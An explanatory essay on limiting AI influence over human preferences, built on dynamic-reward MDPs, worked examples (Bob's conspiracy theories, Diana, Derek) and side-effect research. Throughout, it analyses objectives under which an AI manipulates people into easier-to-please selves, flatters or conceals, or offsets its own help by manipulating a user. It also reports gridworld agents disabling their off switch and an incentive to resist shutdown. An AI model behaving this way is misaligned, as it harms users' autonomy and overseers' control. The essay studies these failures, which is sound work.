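# Limiting an AI's influence on human values: bounds on preference change and agreement among a person's successive selves

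## Why an AI that can change preferences needs more than a preference to satisfy

Most methods for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, start from preferences. Developers collect choices, ratings or demonstrations, fit a numerical score to them, and train the AI to maximize that score. This treats preferences as fixed, but people change what they want, and an AI that deals with the same person for months may be one of the causes. Limits on influence restrict how much an AI may change a person's preferences, or which changes it may cause, on the grounds that an instruction to satisfy the person's preferences leaves open which ones count.

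*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a user called Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Refusing would override what Alice wants now, but complying would ignore an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

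The assistant could also resolve the conflict by changing what Alice wants. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than encouraging good habits. The assistant would then gradually lead her to eat unhealthily without guilt. She would be truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

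People's preferences also change when nobody is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the same six cases in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated case roughly 6–20% of the time, within about two weeks, and more often when the case was hard. Some seem to have simplified their way of deciding over time, while others' answers seem to have varied randomly. Presumably an AI should ignore a change that comes from fatigue and respect one that comes from reflection, but it cannot tell the two apart from the choices alone.

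Better information would resolve some of these cases. If Alice wants fast food only because she has misread a nutrition label, the assistant can aim at what she would want if she knew the facts. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept this as a partial solution but point out that people's preferences also drift, adapt to their circumstances, or change when they deliberately take up a new way of life. In those cases, the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones.

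### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding what it does, usually describes the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to that transition. A policy is a rule for what the AI does in each situation. The horizon, H, is the number of steps that count, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over those steps. An ordinary MDP has a single reward function that the AI's actions cannot change.

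Carroll and colleagues drop that last restriction. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the AI's actions can change both the world and the person's reward function. It has five parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in, each written s.
- Θ, the set of cognitive states the person can be in, each written θ.
- A, the set of actions open to the AI, each written a.
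- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the AI takes action a in state s with the person at θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person at θ assigns when the AI takes action a in state s and the world moves to s′. There is one such function for every θ.

A self is a person in one cognitive state θ, with the reward function by which that state judges the AI's actions. The cognitive state includes preferences, but also beliefs, moods and anything else that affects the judgement. This is broader than "preference" in the everyday sense, and deliberately so: R_θ stands for whatever the best available technique for learning rewards would return if someone ran it on the person in that state, and such techniques pick up hunger, bias and misinformation along with considered values. One might prefer to work with the person's one true reward function.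 But to find it, researchers would need either a complete model of human error or a human in ideal condition to give the feedback, and they have neither. (It is also unclear that there is such a thing to find.)

Any of a person's successive selves can judge any step, including steps that take place when the person is a different self. For example, a sober man can have firm views about what his friends should do with his car keys once he is drunk.

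So it makes sense to hold the judge fixed. EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π when one self, θ, judges every step:

EU_θ(π) = E_π[ R_θ(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_θ(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen under π. The policy may still move the person from one self to another as it runs, but the scoring uses θ throughout.

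A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy maximises EU_θ for every reachable self, where a self is reachable if at least one policy has some chance of producing it. Without normative ambiguity, a policy that every reachable self ranks top is a natural candidate for the right one. When there is ambiguity, someone has to decide how to weigh the selves against one another, or find a way to avoid having to.

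### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main worked example in Carroll and colleagues is a very small DR-MDP. Bob has two possible selves, natural and influenced. The world has only one state, so nothing changes except Bob. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or does nothing, which makes him his natural self.

Natural Bob gives 10 to inaction and −100 to influence. Influenced Bob gives −100 to inaction and 100 to influence. Each applies these scores to every step, including those the other Bob lives through.

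If the AI influences Bob on k of the H steps, natural Bob's total is 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k, and influenced Bob's total is 100k − 100(H − k) = 200k − 100H. Each additional step of influence lowers natural Bob's total by 110 and raises influenced Bob's by 200. The example is normatively ambiguous because natural Bob prefers no influence, while influenced Bob prefers influence at every step.

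The real-time reward objective scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Its appeal is that it uses the preferences of the person having the experience. Bob starts out natural. An AI that always does nothing earns 10 per step, or 10H over H steps. An AI that always influences him loses 100 on the first step, which natural Bob judges, and gains 100 on every later step, because his preferences have changed by then. Its total is 100(H − 1) − 100.

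Inaction yields more total reward than influence over one step (10 against −100) and over two steps (20 against 0). Over three steps, influence yields more (100 against 30), and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. Mixing the two actions does not help, since the best mixed sequence of three steps (wait once, then influence twice) yields only 10. So from three steps on, an AI that maximises real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, against the wishes he had when it started.

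The totals over three steps, with Bob starting as his natural self, depend heavily on the judge:

| Who judges | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, at every step | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob, at every step | −300 | 300 |
| Whichever Bob is present at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Whichever Bob exists at the end | 30 | 300 |

### Why no single moment will do

Whether the initial self is a safe standard depends on where Bob starts. In the table he starts as natural Bob, and by his preferences the AI should stay quiet. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first meets the AI, judging by his initial self means feeding him conspiracy theories permanently, and if he somehow stopped believing them, the AI would push him back. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not fix this problem, called lock-in, since a Bob whom the AI has kept a conspiracy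 theorist may ask for more of the same.

Serving the preferences a person starts with doesn't reliably protect that person either. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he loses 10 points per step by the preferences he has as a poet.

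The final self has hindsight in its favour. People often understand an experience better once it is over. But an AI that only has to please whoever is left at the end has a licence to persuade. With Bob it need not even wait three steps: one act of influence produces a Bob who scores that act at 100, against the 10 that natural Bob would have given to inaction. The standard way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, loosely resembles this objective, because people rate a response after reading it and therefore after it has had its effect on them. Flattery and concealment can both raise the rating. (The resemblance rests on some generous simplifications, such as a rater who comes to every response in the same frame of mind.)

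Real-time reward gives an AI an incentive to produce selves who are easy to please. In the starkest example from Carroll and colleagues, a person's two possible selves agree that the AI should do nothing. The first self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence. The second, which exists only after the AI has influenced the person, gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore acts against the preference of both selves, because the second scores both actions higher than the first does.

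Such incentives also arise outside hand-picked numerical examples. Carroll and colleagues studied DR-MDPs with two selves, where the person can change from the first to the second but not back. They proved that if the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every policy that is optimal under real-time reward causes the change, provided the horizon is long enough. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have nearly this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

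The theorem might suggest keeping the horizon short, which would protect Bob but encourage clickbait. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system with a horizon of one step serves it. A longer horizon gives the system reason to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw the general lesson that existing alignment methods each privilege a different moment in a person's history, mostly implicitly. That seems right, though it is not yet an argument against privileging any particular moment.

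If the numbers are correct, influenced Bob gains more than natural Bob loses, so maximizing real-time reward favors making him a conspiracy theorist. This reasoning assumes that a life is worth the sum of its moments and that 100 from one self means the same as 100 from another. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The selves also can't be relied on to report their numbers honestly. Natural Bob could protect himself by raising his penalty in line with the horizon, influenced Bob could respond by raising his reward, and they could continue this way without end. These problems don't refute real-time reward, but they show that the objective needs an exchange rate between selves, which nobody knows how to measure.

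### Why the mathematics cannot pick the judge

Nothing in the model says that the AI should ignore influenced Bob, though many people will think it should because he is the product of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues make the point with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100; when energised, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100. A nudge makes her energised, and inaction returns her to being tired.

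This case is identical to Bob's except for the names. Yet many people who would side with natural Bob would also side with energised Diana. If they are right in both cases, no general formula based only on the states, probabilities and rewards can give the right answer to both, because it must treat the two cases alike.

One can object that the model leaves out what matters, such as whether the change came about through deception or through exercise. Carroll and colleagues partly concede this. In their formalism, a self can score the AI's actions but cannot directly score the change from one self to another, so natural Bob cannot express an objection to becoming that sort of person. A richer model could include such factors, but someone would still have to decide which ones make a change legitimate and then get people to report them reliably.

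If rewards depend on θ, a quicker technical fix might be to make θ part of the state and write one reward function that takes it as an input. The result looks like an ordinary MDP with a well-defined best policy.

But the designer still has to choose the numbers. When the AI shows natural Bob a conspiracy theory, the enlarged state goes from "natural" to "influenced", and the single function must return one value for that step. Natural Bob's value is −100 and influenced Bob's is 100. A designer who enters −100 because natural Bob is the one present when the AI acts, and who follows the same rule at every other step, has chosen real-time reward, with all its consequences. A designer who enters 100 has let influenced Bob judge the influence that created him. Carroll and colleagues proved that any way of scoring a whole history can be converted to an ordinary MDP, so long as the state keeps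 a record of that history. But the designer must first decide whose judgement counts, and the conversion doesn't help with that decision.

Tan and colleagues note that an AI that combines a person's past, present and future preferences still has to decide how much weight to give each, and it is hard to say where those weights would come from. Natural Bob and influenced Bob would presumably disagree about the weights too.

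### Two ways around the choice

Two families of remedy try to avoid relying on a single authoritative self. The first limits how much the AI may change a person's preferences. It requires them to develop exactly as they would have, or nearly so, under the inaction policy, in which the AI always does nothing. The AI may then serve whichever selves result, because it has had little or no part in choosing them. This approach needs no theory of which preferences are better, but it also does not distinguish between turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and getting Diana off the couch. That is awkward for tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people. Kanwal and Tran also regard preventing all influence as an implausible goal for systems that shape what people see and do.

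The alternative is to require agreement among the selves a person could become. The AI may change the person, even substantially, as long as each of those selves rates the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction. Carroll and colleagues call this property unambiguous desirability. Natural Bob can then veto the conspiracy theories, but influenced Bob also has a veto, as does any other self the AI could bring about, however strange.

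Both remedies give special status to the AI doing nothing, but a designer needs different knowledge for each. To limit how much a person's preferences change, the designer has to estimate who that person would have become without the AI. Agreement among the person's successive selves is possible to secure only if the designer knows every self the person could become and how each would feel about being left alone.

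## Forbidding any change to how preferences would have developed

The strictest limit on influence lets an AI change the world but not who the person becomes. The person must pass through the same selves, with the same probabilities, as they would have if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues express this requirement in a DR-MDP by defining the inaction policy, natural evolution and influence.

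The inaction policy, written π_noop, takes a "no-op" action (short for "no operation") at every step. If the AI followed it, each possible sequence of selves would have some probability:

P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

A person's natural evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of their successive selves under inaction by the AI. A policy π influences the person if it makes at least one sequence more or less likely than it would be under inaction. "Natural" here means "without this AI", so the effects of advertisements, quarrels and other companies' chatbots are all part of a person's natural evolution.

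Under this definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person, regardless of intent. Suppose developers reward an AI only for behaving randomly. The AI gains nothing by changing anyone, but if random behaviour happens to influence the person, the objective still creates an incentive for influence. Earlier definitions counted only cases where control over the person's preferences would raise the AI's score, on the assumption that accidental effects do less harm. Carroll and colleagues use the broader definition because that assumption seems to fail in many real settings and in simulated recommender systems.

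Constrained real-time reward then has the AI maximise

E_π[ R_{θ_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{θ_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_{θ_{H−1}}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

over only those policies π for which

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

The first line is ordinary real-time reward. The second stops the AI from increasing this reward by producing selves who are easy to please. Inaction always satisfies the constraint.

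If Bob starts as his natural self and the AI does nothing, he stays natural at every step. Showing him a conspiracy theory at any step before the last would add influenced Bob to the sequence, so the constraint forbids it and the AI stays quiet. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural self at the second step. The AI must let that happen, even though influenced Bob rates its silence at −100. The constraint therefore prevents lock-in here, whereas judging by Bob's initial self does not.

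### Judging by uninfluenced selves without forbidding influence

Natural evolution can also supply the judge instead of the limit. The natural shifts reward scores each step by the selves the person might have had at that step under inaction, weighted by their probabilities:

E_π[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

The AI's actions cannot change these weights, so the AI gains nothing by turning the person into a more generous judge. If Bob starts out natural, natural Bob judges every step and the AI leaves him alone, as it does under the constraint.

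But this objective still permits influence, and rewards it whenever the uninfluenced selves like the result. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Left alone, he keeps longing and never becomes a poet. Suppose ambitious Derek gives 10 to every step spent as a poet and 0 to every other step, while the Derek who has become a poet gives −10 to steps spent as a poet. Encouragement at one step makes him a poet at the next.

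In the example Carroll and colleagues call the writer's curse, constantly encouraging Derek over three steps produces two steps of poetry. The natural shifts reward scores all three steps by ambitious Derek's preferences, because he would have stayed ambitious if the AI had done nothing. The total is 20, against 0 for inaction, so the AI pushes him into poetry. The Derek who actually lives through those steps would put the total at −20. Under constrained real-time reward, the AI leaves him alone, because encouragement would create a self that inaction never produces.

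Not everyone will see pushing Derek as a failure. People do choose vocations that make them miserable, and a friend who helped Derek into one would not obviously wrong him. The result is harder to defend in the clickbait example, where clickbait pleases users at first but leaves them disillusioned with the feed. A user who had seen only ordinary news would still trust the feed and would rate each new piece of clickbait highly. The natural shifts reward scores content by that user's preferences, so it favours clickbait at every step, long after the real user has stopped enjoying it.

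### A useful action with a very small side effect

The constraint protects Derek, but it can also forbid help that nobody would object to. Suppose Bob's AI has a third action, looking up his bus times, which natural Bob and influenced Bob both rate at 20. If this action affects his preferences exactly as inaction does, Bob stays natural and the constraint allows the action. Over three steps, the AI earns 60 by helping each time, compared with 30 for doing nothing.

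Now suppose that one time in a thousand, Bob comes across a conspiracy theory while checking the bus times and believes it. If the AI does nothing, the probability of influenced Bob at the second step is 0, but if it helps at the first step, that probability is 0.001. The distributions differ, so the constraint forbids that help.

In this example, three steps of help would leave Bob influenced for 0.002 steps on average. Natural Bob and influenced Bob both rate the three steps of help at 60, while natural Bob rates inaction at 30 and influenced Bob rates it at −300. The constraint forbids the help however brief the influence, and would still forbid it if both selves rated it at 20 million. Helping less often doesn't satisfy the constraint. If the AI helps with probability p at the first step, the chance that Bob is influenced at the second is 0.001p, which is zero only if the AI never helps.

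An AI that maximized the natural shifts reward would help here, because natural Bob prefers 20 to 10. An AI would also help under a version of the constraint that allowed a small enough difference between the two distributions.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) made the general objection to hard limits earlier, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An AI that must always be able to return to its starting situation could not make an omelette, however much anyone wanted one, because it could not restore the broken eggs. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward, so that a large enough benefit can outweigh a small effect.

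The one-in-a-thousand figure probably makes the constraint look more workable than it is. A self includes beliefs, so telling Bob that his bus leaves at nine changes his self, and with it how he would rate being told again. Read literally, the constraint therefore forbids answering his question about the bus.

A designer could describe selves more coarsely, such as by tracking only Bob's political views. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examine the same remedy for AIs that must limit their physical effects on the world. Where small disturbances have large consequences, nearly every action leads to a different future, so an AI penalised for differences either does nothing or faces a penalty too weak to prevent real harm. Better prediction makes this worse because the AI detects more differences. A coarser description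 hides some of them, but a small cause can still have an effect large enough to appear in that description. This seems true of people too, since a chance remark can lead to a hobby, and the hobby to new friends.

### Matching the odds while changing the outcome

In another respect the constraint is weaker than it looks, because it compares probabilities rather than what happens to a particular person. Suppose a friend has a 10% chance of visiting Bob, and a visit always converts Bob to conspiracy theories. If the AI does nothing, Bob has a 10% chance of being converted.

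An AI could distract Bob whenever the friend comes, so that he stays natural, and convert Bob itself on one in nine of the occasions when the friend stays away. The friend stays away with probability 0.9, so the probability of influenced Bob is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, exactly as before. If the timing also matches, the AI has not influenced Bob by the definition, although it is responsible for every conversion. It would have a motive to do this if converting Bob served its goals better on some evenings than on others, perhaps because Bob reads more when he is alone.

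*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a physical version of this problem. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The AI should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. Its effect should therefore be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion if it had done nothing. In a simulation, a researcher can do this by running the AI and the inaction policy with the same random numbers. The paper leaves open how to do it outside a simulation, where nobody can rerun Bob's evening without the AI.

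### What counts as doing nothing

Bob's AI has an obvious way to do nothing, but many real systems don't. A news feed has to show posts in some order, and an empty screen would also affect the user. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default, though they call the choice "somewhat arbitrary".

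A designer could instead define inaction as showing posts at random, showing them in chronological order, or running the previous system. The choice determines which changes in the user count as natural. Random posts expose people to things they would never have looked for. Chronological order favours whoever posts most. If the reference is the previous system and that system was making its users angrier, the new one must make them angrier at the same rate.

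The meaning of inaction is unclear even for an assistant that can stay silent. It could mean that the assistant is switched on and never acts, or that nobody ever switched it on. Krakovna and colleagues mention both and use the first. The two can differ because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an AI's presence alone can affect its surroundings. For example, someone with a silent assistant may keep asking it questions, while someone who never had one may ask a friend.

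Inaction can also be dangerous. If an AI takes over a car that is already moving, doing nothing probably means a crash, and it makes little difference whether the imagined inaction begins at the takeover or a minute later. Similarly, for a therapy chatbot that someone has talked to every night for a year, doing nothing means disappearing without warning.

In research on physical side effects, a dangerous reference point makes the standard too lenient. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. An AI judged against inaction therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The preference constraint has a stranger result, because it requires the person's selves to match the reference point exactly. If a user's moods would collapse after a chatbot abruptly withdrew, the constraint forbids the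 chatbot to keep her calm, because doing so would change how she would naturally have developed.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) nevertheless offer a reasonable defence of using inaction as the reference point. They say it should represent what happens by default and need not be safe. If things go badly by default, the AI did not cause the outcome. This defence works for an assistant meeting someone for the first time, but it is much less convincing for a chatbot that created the dependence the user would now suffer from.

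The designer could choose a kinder default, such as reducing the conversations gradually and referring the user to a therapist. The equivalent for the car is to follow the road. Krakovna and colleagues expect such defaults to be hard to define without reference to a particular task. For the chatbot, whoever writes the default also decides which changes in the user are acceptable, and the constraint was supposed to make that decision unnecessary. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define, which seems sensible but leaves open which default to use.

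### Inaction from the start, or inaction from now

The designer also has to decide when the imagined inaction begins. In constrained real-time reward, it begins at the first step. Researchers studying physical side effects have compared this starting point with others in gridworlds, simple simulations where an AI moves around a small board.

A simpler rule would tell the AI to keep everything as it was at the start. Krakovna and colleagues tested such a rule in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish is moving towards a hungry diner. Eating the dish would make the starting state unreachable, and under two of the three penalties they tried, the AI took the sushi off the belt to stop the diner from eating it. The AI left the sushi alone when the reference point was inaction instead. This is a good argument for using the natural evolution of a person's preferences as the reference point,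 rather than their initial preferences. An AI that had to keep preferences fixed would have reason to stop a teenager's preferences from changing as they grew up.

Using inaction from the start as the reference point can also fail. In a second test, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the AI earned 50 points for taking it off. Under many of the penalties, the AI took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the AI had done nothing. The authors call this offsetting, meaning that the AI undoes its own effects to return to the reference point. Penalties that ignored reversible changes could avoid the problem, because taking the vase off is reversible and so left the AI with nothing to offset.

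Constrained real-time reward can produce the same behaviour towards a person. Suppose Alice's assistant acts for four steps. At the first step only, it can sign her up for a running club. She rates this at 20 and inaction at 10. If the assistant then does nothing, she becomes a keen runner at the third step. It can prevent this at the second step by making the club sound dull, an action she rates at 5.

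Doing nothing for four steps earns 40. The constraint forbids signing Alice up and then leaving her alone, because she would become a keen runner, which she would not have done otherwise. But it allows signing her up, putting her off running and then doing nothing, because this leaves her sequence of selves unchanged. That policy earns 20 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 45, the most possible under the constraint. An AI that must not influence a person may therefore have to manipulate her to cancel the effects of its own help.

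One remedy is to start the imagined inaction at the previous step, so that the AI compares each action only with skipping that action. In the vase test, this eliminated offsetting under every penalty. But some offsetting is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. Under this remedy, the AI is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the AI has no reason to close the door.

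| Reference point | Failure in the physical world | Counterpart for preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The AI takes sushi away from a diner | The AI stops a teenager from growing up |
| Inaction from the start | The AI rescues a vase and then puts it back on the belt | The AI signs Alice up for running and then puts her off it |
| Inaction from the previous step | The AI leaves the door open and the wind breaks a vase | The AI gives a user an accurate but frightening answer and never reassures her |

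According to Krakovna and colleagues, whether an AI should offset an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Saving the vase was the purpose of taking it off the belt, but letting in the wind was not part of going shopping. They suggest measuring effects from the start and rewarding the AI for as long as the task stays done, so that it loses reward if it puts the vase back.

Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finish, that a large enough reward for finished states may lead the AI to ignore their side effects, and that an AI rewarded for as long as the task stays done has a reason to resist being switched off. They regard offsetting as unsolved. Preferences present a further obstacle, because no reward for keeping Alice a keen runner can help if a hard constraint rules out her becoming one.

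Suppose the constraint is measured from the previous step, so that each action, followed by inaction, must leave the probabilities of all later selves unchanged. This would stop the assistant from manipulating Alice, but only by forbidding the membership too. Signing her up would immediately violate the constraint, because she would become a runner if the assistant did nothing more.

This stepwise rule is strictly tighter than the original. If a policy satisfies it, the AI's actions can be replaced with inaction one at a time, starting with the last, without changing the distribution over selves. The full policy therefore has the same distribution as inaction throughout, so it also satisfies the original rule. As Alice's case shows, a policy can satisfy the original rule and still violate the stepwise one.

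A different problem arises if the AI replans at each step from the person's current self. Suppose Bob is a conspiracy theorist and the AI follows the natural shifts reward. Bob's influenced self judges only the first step of the plan, because he would return to his natural self by the second if the AI did nothing. So the AI plans to show him one more theory and then stop. But that theory keeps him influenced, so the AI makes the same plan again at the next step and never stops.

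Constrained real-time reward avoids this problem with Bob if each plan covers at least two steps, because the AI must let Bob return to his natural self. But if an earlier version of the AI had permanently turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would remain one even if the new version did nothing. When the baseline is inaction from now on, the new version may therefore keep supplying him with theories.

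If the natural path is measured from the day Bob first used the system, he would believe none of the conspiracy theories. Returning him to that path could also do harm. *Low impact agency*, a 2023 review, warns that reversing old changes may hurt people who have since made decisions that depend on them. Bob might have married someone he met at a conspiracy meeting, for example. The review discusses a compromise that compares the AI with inaction over a limited period. The AI can still have reason to offset its effects within that period, and the comparison misses effects that take longer to appear.

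### When the natural path is a bad one

Suppose Bob's friends will convert him after the first step unless somebody talks him out of it. The AI could talk him out of it in one conversation, but the constraint forbids this because, in this case, Bob would naturally become influenced Bob without the AI.

The constraint has worse effects after Bob is converted. If he will remain a conspiracy theorist whatever the AI shows him, more theories no longer change his sequence of selves. Influenced Bob rates them at 100 each, so the AI supplies them at every later step and earns 10 + 100(H − 1) in total. The constraint therefore stops the AI from converting Bob but lets it benefit when someone else does. And if a useful action would also keep Bob away from his friends, the AI could take it only by making sure he was converted some other way.

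Carroll and colleagues accept that the constraint prevents an AI from helping people develop better preferences than they would have had on their own. That loss may be minor for a tax assistant, but not for a tutor. The constraint also doesn't protect people from other influences, since the effects of a rival company's manipulative chatbot count as part of how their preferences would have developed naturally.

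One could forbid only changes for the worse, but that requires a standard for which preferences are worse. Forbidding all changes also has some safety value. Krakovna and colleagues tested an AI that could disable its own off switch, using two kinds of penalty measured against inaction from the start. Under both kinds, the AI disabled the switch when it was penalised only for losses of options or value, but left the switch alone when it was penalised for gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising every difference can also hinder desirable change, as it does for Bob.

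### The last action

As written, the sequence in the definition of natural evolution stops at θ_{H−1}, the self present when the AI takes its last action. That action determines θ_H, so the AI can use it to change the person without violating the constraint.

Natural Bob is still safe, because he judges the last step and rates influence at −100. The clickbait user isn't safe, because at the last step she still trusts the feed and prefers clickbait. The disillusionment it causes comes after that step, so it isn't counted. Under the literal definition, the best policy is to show news until the last step and then show clickbait. Carroll and colleagues list showing news at every step as the best policy, which follows only if the constraint also covers θ_H. Because of the same gap, the AI can look up Bob's bus times at the third of three steps, despite the one-in-a-thousand risk, for a total of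 10 + 10 + 20 = 40.

With a horizon of one step, the literal constraint rules out no policy, because the sequence contains only θ_0, which the AI cannot affect. This matters for a chatbot whose developers treat each reply as a complete episode.

Adding θ_H to the sequence is an easy fix, but it covers only changes that have happened by then. An AI could sign Alice up for the running club at its last step, and she could become a keen runner as a result two steps after the model ends. The same problem arises with physical side effects. If an AI drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact just after the AI lets go. Krakovna and colleagues simulate further steps in which the AI does nothing, then compare the results with those of inaction. For preferences, the designer would have to predict how the person would keep changing after the AI had stopped, and decide how far ahead to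 look.

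## Bounding the distance from uninfluenced preferences

The strict constraint forbids looking up Bob's bus times because of a one-in-a-thousand chance of converting him. A designer can avoid this by allowing a small amount of influence. The loosened constraint sets a budget, ε, for the distance between how the person's selves evolve under the AI's policy and how they would evolve naturally:

D( P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π), P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop) ) ≤ ε

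The AI maximises real-time reward over all policies that stay within the budget. A budget of zero brings back the strict constraint. With any larger budget, the result depends heavily on the choice of D.

Total variation is the easiest distance to interpret. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, it is half the sum of the differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between P and Q runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Under a budget of 0.05, the AI cannot raise the probability that Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist by more than five percentage points. The same limit applies to anything else about his sequence of selves.

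Suppose Bob starts as his natural self and the horizon is ten steps. He stays natural under inaction, so the total variation is the probability that the AI converts him. Doing nothing earns 100. Converting him at the first step and showing him theories from then on earns 800, and any delay would lower that. So the best policy with a budget of 0.05 converts Bob at the first step with probability 0.05 and otherwise never converts him. Its expected reward is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 800 = 135.

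The budget allows looking up the bus times, since doing so at each of ten steps adds less than 0.01 to the chance that Bob is converted. But the AI has no reason to reserve the rest of the budget for such accidents. It benefits from converting Bob deliberately, so it uses what remains for that.

Diana, the tired user whose trainer can nudge her off the couch, has the same numbers as Bob, so the trainer nudges her one time in 20. Someone who thinks the AI should never convert Bob but always nudge Diana will find that the budget allows slightly too much influence on Bob and far too little on Diana.

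### The two directions of KL divergence

Researchers in machine learning more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence between P and Q is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result, so a designer has to decide which distribution goes first.

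KL(policy ‖ inaction) is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a sequence of selves that inaction never produces. Bob's conversion is such a sequence, so no finite budget permits it, even with a probability of one in a billion. As before, any finite budget also forbids the bus times.

KL(inaction ‖ policy) sums over only the sequences that inaction can produce. If the AI converts Bob with probability p, the divergence is −ln(1 − p). A budget of 0.05 then allows a 4.9% chance of conversion and an expected reward of 134, about the same as under total variation. A budget of 1, which may seem modest, allows a 63% chance of conversion.

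The ban under KL(policy ‖ inaction) is also fragile, because it holds only if the natural probability is exactly zero. If Bob had a one-in-a-million chance of the same conversion without the AI, a budget of 0.05 would let the AI raise it to about 0.6%. If the natural chance were 1%, the AI could raise it to about 5.5%. A designer has to estimate these probabilities from data, and can't tell from data alone whether an event is impossible or just very rare. Whether the constraint bans an outcome may therefore depend on what probability the statistical model assigns to events that don't appear in the data.

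### Hard bounds and penalties

A designer can penalise influence instead of capping it. The AI then maximises real-time reward minus λ·D, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues preferred this form for physical side effects.

With total variation as the distance, Bob's AI scores 100 + 700p − λp if it converts him with probability p, where λ is the penalty per unit of distance. It converts him for certain if λ is below 700 and never does if λ is above 700. At exactly 700 every p is equally good, so no value of λ gives the AI a reason to choose 5% in particular.

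Penalizing KL(inaction ‖ policy) can lead the AI to choose an intermediate probability p of converting Bob, because the penalty rises ever more steeply as p approaches 1. The AI maximizes 100 + 700p + λ ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1 − λ/700. Setting λ = 665 therefore gives a 5% chance of conversion, the same as a hard bound of 0.051 on the divergence. But the two match only for these rewards. If the horizon doubles to 20 steps, converting Bob adds 1,600 to the reward instead of 700, and the same λ gives a 58% chance of conversion. The hard bound would still limit it to 5%.

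In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found a similar sensitivity in simulated robots. They rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but penalized it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot ignored the zone and accumulated a very large total penalty, while with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

The usual remedy is to let the training process find the price. In a constrained MDP, the designer adds a cost to each transition, alongside the reward, and sets a limit d on the expected total cost. For Bob, the cost could be 1 when he first leaves his natural path, with d = 0.05. (If the natural evolution is itself random, the distance is harder to break up into costs like this, because it compares two whole distributions.) After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price ν, known as a Lagrange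 multiplier:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C − d))

Here J_C is the expected total cost of the current policy and α sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty weight rises while J_C is above its limit and falls while J_C is below it.

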